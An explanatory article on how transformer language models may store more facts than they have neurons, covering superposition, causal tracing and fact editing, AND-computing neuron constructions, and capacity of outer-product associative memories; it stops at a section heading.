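# How language models store more facts than they have neurons, and why the mechanism may not be readable

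## What do "fact", "neuron" and "superposition" mean here?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given a question about the year of George Washington's birth, an example from *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024), it will answer "1732". It can do this without consulting an outside source, so the answer must be stored somewhere in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. How the parameters store such answers is only partly understood. One puzzle is that models seem to hold more facts than they have neurons, the small computing units inside them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of individual neurons in language models, gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 model that had about 5 million neurons and could probably recognise more people than that by name, though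 this is only a plausible guess because nobody has counted them.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which each fact uses many neurons, each neuron serves many facts, and the resulting interference is small enough that the model still produces the right answer. If this is correct, it explains how a model can store more facts than it has neurons, but it also means that nobody can look up a fact by finding a single neuron that stores it.

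### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models today are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word; "Michael Jordan" is typically two tokens. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of d numbers, and then keeps a running vector of the same length at each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, a description that dates back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its own output to it, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model scores the final vector against one output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the prediction.

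Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the stream at "Jordan" can also encode that the previous token was "Michael". The feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately. Earlier research located much of a model's factual knowledge in the feed-forward layers, though Nichani and colleagues prove that attention weights can store facts too.

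In its simplest form, the feed-forward layer computes

F(x) = Vᵀσ(Wx).

Here x is the vector from the residual stream, W and V are matrices with m rows and d columns, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The layer has m neurons. Neuron i owns row i of W, its input weights wᵢ, and row i of V, its output weights vᵢ. Written out neuron by neuron, the formula is a sum:

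F(x) = σ(w₁·x)v₁ + σ(w₂·x)v₂ + … + σ(wₘ·x)vₘ.

A neuron measures how well x matches its input weights and passes the result through σ to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies its output weights by the activation and adds the result to the stream. The input determines only the size and sign of this contribution, because the output weights fix its direction.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses the word "neuron" only for these units, not for the coordinates of the residual stream, because one could rotate the stream's axes and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing how the model behaves. Rotating the axes of the hidden units would generally change its behavior, since the function σ acts on each unit separately.

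Many newer models use a gated version, B((Ax) ⊙ σ(Gx)), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Neuron i now has two sets of input weights, row aᵢ of A and row gᵢ of G, and its activation, (aᵢ·x)σ(gᵢ·x), scales column i of B. Each neuron therefore has three weight vectors instead of two, but it still adds a fixed direction at variable strength.

### Facts, scores and margins

A fact, for present purposes, is a pairing of a key with a value, where nothing about the key gives the value away. "Michael Jordan, plays the sport of" is a key and "basketball" is its value. Inside the model both are vectors: the key k enters the lookup, and the value u stands for the correct answer. (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are a different thing.)

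Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, define a fact set as a map f from a list of keys to a list of values, so that f(i) is the position of the right value for key i. Several keys may share a value, as many athletes share a sport. A layer F stores the fact set if, for every key kᵢ and every wrong value uⱼ,

F(kᵢ)·u₍f(i)₎ > F(kᵢ)·uⱼ.

The correct value must score higher than every other value. As long as it does, the output can differ a lot from the correct value vector. Nichani and colleagues use the same rule. They attribute part of the gain in capacity to this looser requirement, since older associative memories (networks that return a stored item when given its cue) had to reproduce the target exactly.

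The margin is the score of the correct value minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong value. If the layer's output for Michael Jordan scores 0.9 with "basketball", 0.4 with "baseball" and 0.1 with "football", the margin is 0.5. A fact set counts as stored when its worst margin is above zero. In practice, a margin barely above zero may not be enough, because attention delivers a slightly noisy key. When Garcia and colleagues inserted a fact-storing layer into a small transformer, the transformer recalled facts reliably only once the worst margin was clearly positive.

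Capacity is the largest number of facts that a layer of a given size can store, no matter which facts we choose. We include that last condition because even a small layer could store a million facts if they all had the same answer.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

Whether stored items interfere with each other depends on how much their vectors overlap. For two vectors of length 1, the dot product measures this overlap. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions.

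A d-dimensional space has room for vastly more than d directions that are almost orthogonal. The dot product of two random unit vectors is about 1/√d in size, with either sign. That is 0.1 for d = 100 and 0.009 for d = 12,288, the width of GPT-3's residual stream. Even among a million random vectors in the larger space, the worst pair overlaps by only about 0.06. For a fixed tolerance, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. Careful arrangement cannot push the overlaps much lower, because the Welch bound implies that when the vectors far outnumber the dimensions, some pair must overlap by roughly 1/√d or more.

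Something like this geometry appears in trained models. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the output vectors that four families of open models use to score tokens. These models have tens of thousands of tokens in their vocabularies, but at most a few thousand to perhaps ten thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between the vectors fell roughly as 1/d as the width d grew, which is how random directions behave. This is evidence about the last step of the model, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the analysis did not measure the intermediate layers.

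Small overlaps also add up. Suppose k random directions are active at once, each at strength 1, and we try to read the strength of another. The active directions add interference, or cross-talk, of about √(k/d) to the reading. With d = 12,288, ten active directions produce interference of about 0.03, which is negligible next to a signal of 1, but twelve thousand produce interference about as large as the signal. The extra directions are therefore useful only if few of them are active at once.

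### Superposition, and why sparsity matters

A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", that has its own direction in the network. Features are in superposition when a network represents more of them than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. The standard reference is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which demonstrated superposition in small trained networks. The idea is older, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces its modern form to earlier work on embeddings.

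The toy model compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector, h = Wx, then estimates the original values as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned vector of offsets. Training penalises the squared error, with more weight on the more important features. The experimenters varied sparsity, which is how often a feature is zero. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions.

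Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to check by hand. Two features must share a single number, and each is on with probability p, independently of the other. The first contributes +1 when on and the second −1. If only one is on, the sign shows which, and a ReLU readout recovers it exactly. If both are on, they cancel, and the readout misses both, so the expected squared error is 2p². Giving the number to one feature and always reporting the other as off has an expected squared error of p. For p = 0.01, the errors are 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without, a factor of fifty, and sharing has the lower error until p reaches one half. Sharing works well for rare features because it causes errors only when both are on at once, which happens much less often than the dropped feature being on.

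It is less certain how much of this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues chose the features and their sparsity themselves, and they said it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks. A network also does not have to overlap features just because the data contains many of them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that, in the same toy model, directions can stay orthogonal as long as the network represents no more features than it has dimensions and ignores the rest.

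Researchers can directly observe that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as dice and poetry. Superposition would explain this, because if a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must serve several features. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are still orthogonal and nothing has been compressed. Shi and colleagues also review work in which random initialisation and training pressures produced polysemantic neurons in networks with more dimensions than they needed. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition. To establish superposition, researchers have to show that the layer as a whole carries more recoverable features than it has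 dimensions.

### Holding features and storing a lookup table

The toy model stores existing features and recovers them, while a factual lookup has to produce something new, since the name "Michael Jordan" does not contain "basketball". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls the first kind of sharing representational superposition and the second computational superposition. It notes that computational superposition is less well understood because the nonlinear function σ complicates the interference.

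Interference has a different source when a network looks up facts. When a network reads one feature out of a vector, the noise comes from the other features active on that input. A fact lookup receives a single key, but the same weights store all the facts. In the designs that Garcia and colleagues analyse, each of the other facts adds a term to the output, whose size depends on how closely its key resembles the one in the query. The noise therefore grows with the number of stored facts, even though each query looks up only one.

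Representation and computation also have different limits. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that must be able to compute any task in a family built from pairs of on/off features. A layer of width m can represent a number of sparse features exponential in m, but with fixed precision and depth, a network of that width can compute only about m²/log m new ones. Since a square layer of width m has m² weights, the number of parameters limits computation.

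A lookup can work without superposition. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) builds one from the same formula, Vᵀσ(Wx), with orthogonal embeddings and three dedicated neurons for every pairing of a subject with an answer. This lookup recalls every fact perfectly, and anyone could read it. But overlapping embeddings permit a much smaller layer, such as one that adds the facts together in shared weights.

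### Neurons, parameters and bits

Each neuron in a large language model has thousands of weights, so storing "more facts than neurons" is less paradoxical than it would be if a neuron were a single slot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes a model with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and feed-forward layers four times as wide. That gives 49,152 neurons per layer and about 4.7 million in all. Each neuron has 12,288 input weights and as many output weights, or 24,576 in total. Together, the neurons' weights make up about 116 billion of the model's 175 billion parameters.

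The information in a fact is best measured in bits. Picking one of three sports takes about 1.6 bits, and picking one of 50,000 equally likely answers takes about 15.6. Storing N arbitrary facts with M possible answers each takes N log₂M bits, however they are arranged. If each weight in GPT-3 could hold one usable bit, an assumption made purely for illustration, a single neuron's weights would have room for more than 1,500 facts with 50,000 possible answers each. This calculation does not show that training can reach that capacity, although Nichani and colleagues cite experiments in which the information that transformers stored grew in proportion to their parameter count.

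A network can thus store well over one fact per neuron, but the number of facts it can store per parameter is limited by how many bits each parameter holds. Garcia and colleagues prove that if this number of bits is fixed, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to N log M. In theory, more precise parameters can reduce the number needed. Nichani and colleagues mention constructions that memorise N labels with only about √N parameters, but each parameter then needs about √N bits, so the total is still about N bits.

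## What must a feed-forward layer compute to recall a fact?

To continue "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to recognise the two-token combination "Michael Jordan" and turn it into a vector that favours "basketball". Several lines of evidence indicate that much of this happens in the feed-forward layers, at the last token of the name. Attention does some of it too, and how much seems to depend on the model family.

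### Where recall happens

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual description of the feed-forward layer as a memory. It describes a neuron's input weights as a key, which matches a pattern in the text, and its output weights as a value, which favours certain next tokens. (This key and value belong to a neuron, whereas the key and value of a fact are an input and an answer.) On this description, a layer contains exactly as many memories as neurons.

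Researchers took 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students identified at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Some neurons responded to text ending in a particular word, others to a topic such as television shows. But a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. Still, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) rates the per-neuron description almost level with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a layer's activity into separate features.

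In 2022 Dai and colleagues proposed that a fact has its own "knowledge neurons", which researchers can locate and manipulate. They worked with BERT-style models, which fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. If each fact had at least one neuron to itself, a model could store no more facts than it has neurons.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to look for the layers involved in recalling a fact. The method runs the model three times. In the first run, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle" disrupts the prediction. In the third, the experimenters keep the noise but restore one internal vector to its value from the first run, then measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. Over 1,000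 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the output of a feed-forward layer at the last token of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, with the largest recovery in the middle layers. Restoring attention's output at that token recovered only 1.6 points.

Meng and colleagues then edited facts by treating the layer's second weight matrix as an associative memory whose key is the whole pattern of neuron activations. They added one term to the matrix so that the pattern for the Space Needle would return a vector for "Paris". On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. The stronger evidence for their method was that its edits also worked on rephrased questions and left unrelated facts unchanged, while earlier methods, including the one based on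 knowledge neurons, failed at one or the other. Such an edit changes the output weights of many neurons at once, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a few neurons store a fact.

However, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the original fact was stored. Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that one can change a fact by editing weights away from the place where tracing locates it. This discrepancy prompted Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to switch off parts of the computation instead. They tested GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each, and looked at the 50 tokens ranked highest by the vector at the end of a subject's name. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback". Setting ten consecutive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 to zero at that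 position reduced the share of subject-related words in the list by about 88%. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

These and similar experiments suggest that recall happens in three steps. Early feed-forward layers add attributes of the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. Attention carries the relation, such as "plays the sport of", to the end of the prompt. Attention in the upper layers then fetches the requested attribute from the name. In GPT-2, the attention update in at least one layer had the model's final answer as its top token for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for the feed-forward updates. In 30% of these attention extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer, so attention appears to store some facts too. When a prompt begins with the name, the relation comes after the token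 where the early layers do their lookup, so those layers have to recognise "Michael Jordan" on its own.

To test whether this holds beyond the GPT family, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts per model. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar peak in the early feed-forward layers. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model distilled into a Qwen architecture, the early attention layers mattered more. The evidence for this exception is somewhat mixed, because cutting those attention layers out of the restored run barely reduced the effect. Choe and colleagues concluded that the cut had been too weak, and a stronger intervention, which set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, again pointed to attention. Although the models they present in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion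 parameters, the results are a reason not to assume that every transformer stores its facts in the same place.

A feed-forward layer can store facts for the rest of a transformer to use, at least when the rest is trained to use them. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer trained around a frozen layer of stored facts. The test is whether the transformer's answers change to match when a layer storing different facts is swapped in. The transformer learned to use its fact layer under several restrictions, including having no residual connections and having attention weights fixed so that they only copy. Language models don't have these restrictions, so the experiment shows that this division of labour is possible but not whether ordinary training produces it.

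### Why a name is a hard key

At the token "Jordan", the feed-forward layers receive roughly the embedding of "Jordan" plus a vector for "Michael" that attention has copied from the previous position. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found this approximation good enough to recover most athletes' sports from a real model.

Suppose the layer were a linear map f. Then f of a sum is the sum of the separate contributions, and

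f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan),

since both sides contain the same four tokens. Now imagine that all four are real athletes, that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, and that Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan play baseball. Take each name's basketball score minus its baseball score. To store the facts, this difference must be positive for the first pair of names and negative for the second. But the two pairs have the same total, so it cannot be. No linear layer can store these four facts, however large it is.

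Adding a constant offset changes nothing, because both sides receive it twice. A single "basketball neuron" has the same limitation. If its input before the ReLU is above zero for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the inputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan have the same positive total, so the neuron must also fire on at least one of them. This matters less when the swapped name belongs to nobody in particular, but training text about many people will often contain the same first names and surnames in different combinations.

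The layer must compute a logical AND, a signal that is 1 when the first name is Michael and the surname is Jordan, and 0 otherwise. What Google DeepMind calls the non-linear excess measures how far a quantity is from being linear. It is the quantity's value with both tokens present, minus its values with only one present, plus its value with neither. An AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and a linear function always gives 0. A linear imitation of AND must therefore be off by at least a quarter in at least one of the four cases, because its errors must together make up the missing 1. The formula (is_michael + is_jordan)/2 − 1/4 is off by exactly a quarter in all four.

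Nonlinearities other than ReLU also work. Three neurons that square their input compute an exact AND, since [(a + b)² − a² − b²]/2 = ab. The lookup in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* uses squaring neurons. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) adds a subject token to a relation token and recovers the answer with a small feed-forward network of order R log N neurons, for N subjects and R relations. The nonlinearity can also be in attention. A variant of the model has no feed-forward network and gives each relation its own attention head, which makes the nonlinear selection.

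### One neuron per name

With a ReLU, a single neuron can compute an AND:

ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1).

For Michael Jordan this is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. For Michael Smith it is ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, for Keith Jordan it is ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, and for Tim Duncan it is ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0. The neuron's input weights are the sum of the directions for "Michael" and "Jordan", and its offset is −1.

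If the token directions overlap slightly, the two readings will be off, and Michael Smith might produce 0.03 instead of 0. A higher threshold fixes this. The neuron 2·ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1.5) still returns 1 for Michael Jordan, but it returns 0 for any total up to 1.5, so the wrong names still produce 0 even if their total is off by nearly one half.

The neuron's output weights can then hold the vector for "basketball", or the sum of the vectors for everything the model knows about Michael Jordan. A layer built this way would be easy to read because each neuron would stand for one name, but it could store no more names than it has neurons. Google DeepMind points out that such a layer involves no superposition. Its team also found that the neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan mostly didn't matter for another, which is evidence against a gate that outputs everything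 about him at once.

For a layer to handle more names than it has neurons, each neuron must respond to many names, but the four-name constraint rules out the most obvious way to do this.

### Reading many ANDs from few neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) analyses a less obvious arrangement that does work. The task, called the universal AND, starts with m features that are each on or off. The layer must make the AND of every pair readable, meaning that for each pair some fixed weighted sum of the neurons' activations is within ε of the correct value, 0 or 1. Using one neuron per pair takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons.

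In this design, each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, with a weight of 1 for each and an offset of −1, so it fires when at least two of its features are on. Averaging the activations of all the neurons that take both the Michael and Jordan features as input indicates whether both are on.

An example with made-up numbers shows why this works. There are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with probability 0.05. A neuron then reads about 50 features, each feature reaches about 500 neurons, and any two features share about 25. If the input is Michael Jordan, all 25 neurons shared by "Michael" and "Jordan" receive 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so their average is 1. If the input is Michael Smith, each of these neurons receives 1 − 1 = 0 unless it also reads "Smith". About one in twenty do, so the average is about 0.05. If the input is Tim Duncan, a shared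 neuron fires only if it also reads both "Tim" and "Duncan", and the average drops to 0.0025.

10,000 neurons make 499,500 ANDs readable, about 50 per neuron, and each neuron takes part in more than 1,200 of them. The four-name constraint no longer applies, because the names Michael Jordan and Michael Duncan switch on almost entirely different sets of neurons even though they share a token. Google DeepMind compares this kind of step to hashing, which turns similar inputs into codes that look unrelated. A later layer, or the output weights of the same one, can then use each name as a nearly independent key.

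The numbers above are averages. Among half a million pairs, a few will share only about six neurons instead of 25, and with so few, one or two coincidences produce a large error. Most of the technical work in the theorems goes into making the error small for every pair at once.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first five rows of the table give results from Hänni and colleagues, and the last two give results from Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). O means "at most of this order", Õ means the same but ignores powers of the logarithm, and Ω means "at least of this order". A circuit is a network of AND-like gates arranged in layers, and its width is the number of gates in a layer.

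| Task | Features on at once | Error | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, each feature on its own input coordinate | at most s, fixed | below ε | Õ(1/ε²) |
| All pairs, input features in superposition | at most s, fixed | below ε | Õ(√m/ε²) |
| All pairs, random untrained weights, each feature on its own coordinate | at most s | below ε, except with negligible probability | about 1/ε², up to logarithms |
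| A shallow circuit of width m, in one layer | at most s at every stage | Õ(m^(−1/3)) | Õ(√m), growing exponentially with the circuit's depth |
| A deep circuit of width m, in twice as many layers | at most s at every stage | below ε, for all but a negligible fraction of inputs | Õ(m^(2/3)s²) |
| Any chosen, ordered list of m′ pairs | at most 2 | none | O(√m′ log m′) |
| The same, as a lower limit for any design | 2 | wrong on fewer than half of the test inputs | Ω(√(m′ log m′)), at a fixed number of bits per weight |

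The abstract by Hänni and colleagues gives m^(2/3) neurons for all pairs with inputs in superposition, but their theorem for that case gives √m. The larger figure matches the deep-circuit case, where the network has to clean up errors after every step to keep them from growing across layers. Shi and colleagues note that the proof for deep circuits is only a sketch. The random design also extends to longer names. With an offset of −2 instead of −1, a neuron fires when at least three of its features are on, and the same averaging reads off three-token combinations.

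The powers of the logarithm ignored above are large here. The proof of the first result uses a width of order (log m)⁸/ε². For a million features, Shi and colleagues calculate that the eighth power alone is about 25 billion. With an error of 0.1, and taking the constant as 1, the width becomes 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as giving each of the 500 billion pairs its own neuron. The theorem describes how the required width grows for very large m, and isn't useful for a layer with 49,152 neurons. Smaller cases can do much better on average than the theorem guarantees, as the example with 10,000 neurons shows.

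If a layer's weights are all drawn at random from a bell curve and never trained, we can still read "Michael and Jordan" from it by adding the outputs of the neurons whose weights for the two tokens have the same sign, subtracting the outputs of the others, and rescaling. The errors shrink roughly as 1/√d for d neurons. An AND can therefore be readable even if the layer never learned it and the model never uses it. Hänni and colleagues conclude that finding a feature with a linear probe (a weighted sum fitted to detect it) is weak evidence that the model relies on the feature.

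Adler and Shavit set a harder task, in which the same architecture must handle any choice of m′ pairs, and any order of their answers, by changing only its weights. They find a lower limit on the information in the weights by counting. The m′ answers can appear in m′! different orders, and each order needs a different setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log₂ m′. For a million pairs this is about 18 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that would take 2.3 million weights, or one square layer about 1,500 neurons wide. The argument applies however the network computes its answers. It also holds if the network makes a fair number of mistakes, because many of the possible choices differ from each other on a large share of inputs.

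Adler and Shavit's own design comes close to this limit. It gives each wanted AND a random set of neurons, its "output channel", and routes both of its tokens to that set with an offset of −1. A clean-up step then averages over the channel and removes the remaining noise, so the final answers are exact. The method works poorly when one feature, such as a common first name, takes part in very many ANDs, because that feature then sends activity into too many channels. Adler and Shavit handle these cases with separate circuits. If v features can be on at once instead of two, the width grows by a factor of about v2^v log m.

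Shi and colleagues explain that the universal AND doesn't contradict their lower limit because it performs a different task. With inputs in superposition, it makes about m²/2 ANDs readable with a width of about √m, far below the square root of the number of ANDs. But "all pairs" is one fixed task, so the weights don't need to encode which pairs someone wants or in what order, and the counting argument behind the limit doesn't apply.

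### Does training find such circuits?

None of these designs came out of training. Shi and colleagues review experiments on whether training would produce them, and the results are mixed. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing in superposition. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task had accidentally included a linear term, and the advantage vanished when they removed it.

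Also in 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network of 50 neurons on the task without the linear term. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons and used each neuron for 10 to 12 features. When they moved the activity for one feature onto the neurons of another, the output changed to the other feature every time. Whether features shared neurons thus depended on the loss. Language models train on a different loss from either of these, so the result does not show whether their features would share neurons.

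The evidence for pairwise ANDs is more direct. Adler and Shavit report that a follow-up study found output channels in small networks after ordinary training. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a trained model of the universal AND, whereas the theoretical designs generally keep most weights at zero to limit interference. A trained network may well share neurons in a different way from those proved possible. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* extends the theory from single gates to whole small networks packed inside a large one, and finds that the number that fit depends on their total parameters, not their neurons. A later correction changed some of the mathematics but kept the main conclusions.

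### From readable pairs to stored answers

A layer can make every pair of first and last names readable from its activations without recalling any facts. The activations contain equally usable signals for Michael Jordan, Michael Duncan, Tim Jordan and every other combination, whether or not such a person exists, but nothing that connects Michael Jordan with basketball. Random weights can produce these signals because the signals involve no knowledge of the world.

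Storing facts means choosing some of the pairs and attaching an arbitrary answer to each. In the formula Vᵀσ(Wx), the input weights W could be random and the same for every set of facts. The output weights V would then have to pick out the signal for each known name and convert it into the vector for the right answer. A layer that covers 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames can make a million combinations readable without storing any information about athletes. Recording which of three sports goes with 100,000 of those combinations takes about 160,000 bits, which the weights have to store.

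Adler and Shavit separate the two problems for the same reason. ANDs follow a rule that a network can exploit, so memorising the correct output for every possible input would be extremely wasteful. Arbitrary answers follow no rule, and Adler and Shavit therefore warn that lower limits for memorisation do not carry over directly to ANDs. The universal AND shows that a few neurons can distinguish a great many names, but it does not establish how many answers the output weights can attach to those names before the small errors in the readings add up to a wrong answer.

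## How can a layer hold more facts than it has neurons?

A layer can hold more facts than it has neurons by adding all the facts together in the same weights. This works if the resulting errors cancel well enough, which depends on the number of facts, the number of neurons, and the width of the vectors. The calculation is easiest for a memory that is a single matrix with no neurons, and most of it also applies to a feed-forward layer.

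### Adding facts together in one matrix

Take N facts, numbered so that key kᵢ belongs with value uᵢ, and let every vector have d coordinates and length 1. The outer product uᵢkᵢᵀ is a d × d matrix. Its entry in row a and column b is coordinate a of uᵢ times coordinate b of kᵢ. The memory is the sum of these matrices:

M = u₁k₁ᵀ + u₂k₂ᵀ + … + u_N k_Nᵀ.

To look up a fact, multiply M by its key:

M kᵢ = uᵢ + the sum over all other facts t of (kₜ·kᵢ)uₜ.

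The key's dot product with itself is 1, so the right value comes out at full strength. Every other stored value comes out too, scaled by the dot product of its key with the query key.

This is one of the oldest ideas in neural computing. According to The Gradient's *Don't Forget About Associative Memories*, Karl Steinbuch proposed the first associative memory in computer science, the Lernmatrix, in 1961. Kohonen's *Correlation Matrix Memories* (1972) stores pairs of keys and data by adding up the products of their components, which gives exactly the matrix M. It also discusses a version that keeps only a random sample of the matrix's elements and sets the rest to zero. Anderson's *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (1972) reaches the same rule from a model of the brain in which the connection between two neurons changes in proportion to the product of their activities.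 Researchers call such memories Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who suggested in 1949 that neurons active together strengthen their connections.

If the keys are orthogonal, the unwanted terms vanish and M returns each value exactly. The simplest orthogonal keys are one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying M by the i-th one-hot vector picks out column i, which is uᵢ. The matrix is then a readable table with one column per fact. But there are only d one-hot vectors of length d, so the table holds only d facts. As Nichani and colleagues point out, a matrix memory can hold more than d facts only if its keys overlap.

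With more than d facts, however, exact recall is no longer possible for arbitrary values. In *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973) looked for a matrix that would reproduce each recorded item by a linear operation. Such a matrix exists as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others. The keys can overlap, but the matrix is then not the plain sum M. But among any d + 1 keys in d dimensions, at least one is a weighted sum of the others, so its output must be the same weighted sum of their outputs, whatever value we wanted it to have.

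### Choosing from a list instead of reproducing the answer

The best-known associative memory, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, has a similar limit. It is a network of units that are each +1 or −1, with connections built from the same sum of outer products. Each stored pattern serves as both key and value. Given a damaged version of a stored pattern, the network updates its units until it settles, ideally on the original. If it holds too many patterns, it can settle on "spurious memories" that nobody stored. *Learning About Learning* (2026) compares this to recalling a random person when shown a familiar face, and estimates that a network of n units can hold about 0.15n patterns if we tolerate errors in 1% of the units.

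A language model only has to pick the right token from a fixed vocabulary. Nichani and colleagues show that this easier task raises the capacity of a matrix from about d associations to about d². They need only the average and spread of the margin to show this.

Draw all keys and values at random from the sphere. The margin of fact i over a rival value uⱼ is (uᵢ − uⱼ)·Mkᵢ. Its average is 1, because the right value contributes 1 and everything else averages to zero. Its variance is very nearly

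2/d + 2N/d².

The second term comes from the other facts. For each of them, the overlap of its key with kᵢ has a mean square of 1/d, and the overlap of its value with uᵢ − uⱼ has a mean square of 2/d, so each fact contributes their product, 2/d². The first term is the small contribution from the overlap between the right value and the rival value and the overlap between kᵢ and the rival's key.

The noise therefore has a standard deviation of about √(2N)/d, which is small as long as N is well below d². Take d = 1,000 and N = 5,000, five times as many facts as dimensions. The variance is 0.002 + 0.010 = 0.012, so the standard deviation is about 0.11. Each of the 5,000 keys has 4,999 rivals, which makes about 25 million comparisons, and a fact is lost if the noise exceeds the margin in any one of its comparisons. The largest of 25 million draws from a bell curve is about 5.8 standard deviations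 above the mean, or 0.64 here. This is less than the average margin of 1, so the layer should recall every fact. By the same estimate, the memory starts to fail at about 12,000 facts.

The theorem by Nichani and colleagues makes this argument rigorous but requires a larger d² for the same N. As *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) restates it, the outer-product memory works when d² is much larger than N(log N)⁴. The fourth power comes from the method of proof. The margin is a degree-four polynomial in the random coordinates, and the general bound on how far such a polynomial deviates from its average is weaker than the bound for a bell curve. In experiments with trained matrices, Nichani and colleagues found that d² had to grow only in proportion to N log N. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a sharp limit for the best possible matrix,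 N log N = d²/2, or about 46,000 facts at d = 1,000. Simply adding the outer products thus stores roughly a quarter as many facts as the best matrix could, but the number still grows with d².

A Hopfield network and an outer-product memory of the same size hold nearly the same amount of information, though the outer-product memory holds far more items. A Hopfield network of 1,000 units has a million connections and holds about 150 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or 150,000 bits. An outer-product memory with a million weights holds about 12,000 facts. Each fact is a choice among 12,000 values, which takes 13.6 bits, so the total is about 163,000 bits. Each item is smaller because the value vectors already exist elsewhere in the model, and the memory only has to select the right one.

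Training can find this matrix easily. If the loss only rewards a high score for the correct value, one step of gradient descent starting from a zero matrix produces M, up to scale.

The theorem assumes that no two keys share a value. If every athlete instead plays either basketball or baseball, the difference between the scores for the two sports is a single weighted sum of the key's coordinates, so the memory has to separate the two groups of keys with one flat boundary through the origin. For random keys and arbitrary groups, this works only up to about 2d keys, whatever matrix we choose. Nichani and colleagues likewise note that capacity can fall to about d when values repeat.

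### From a matrix to a layer of neurons

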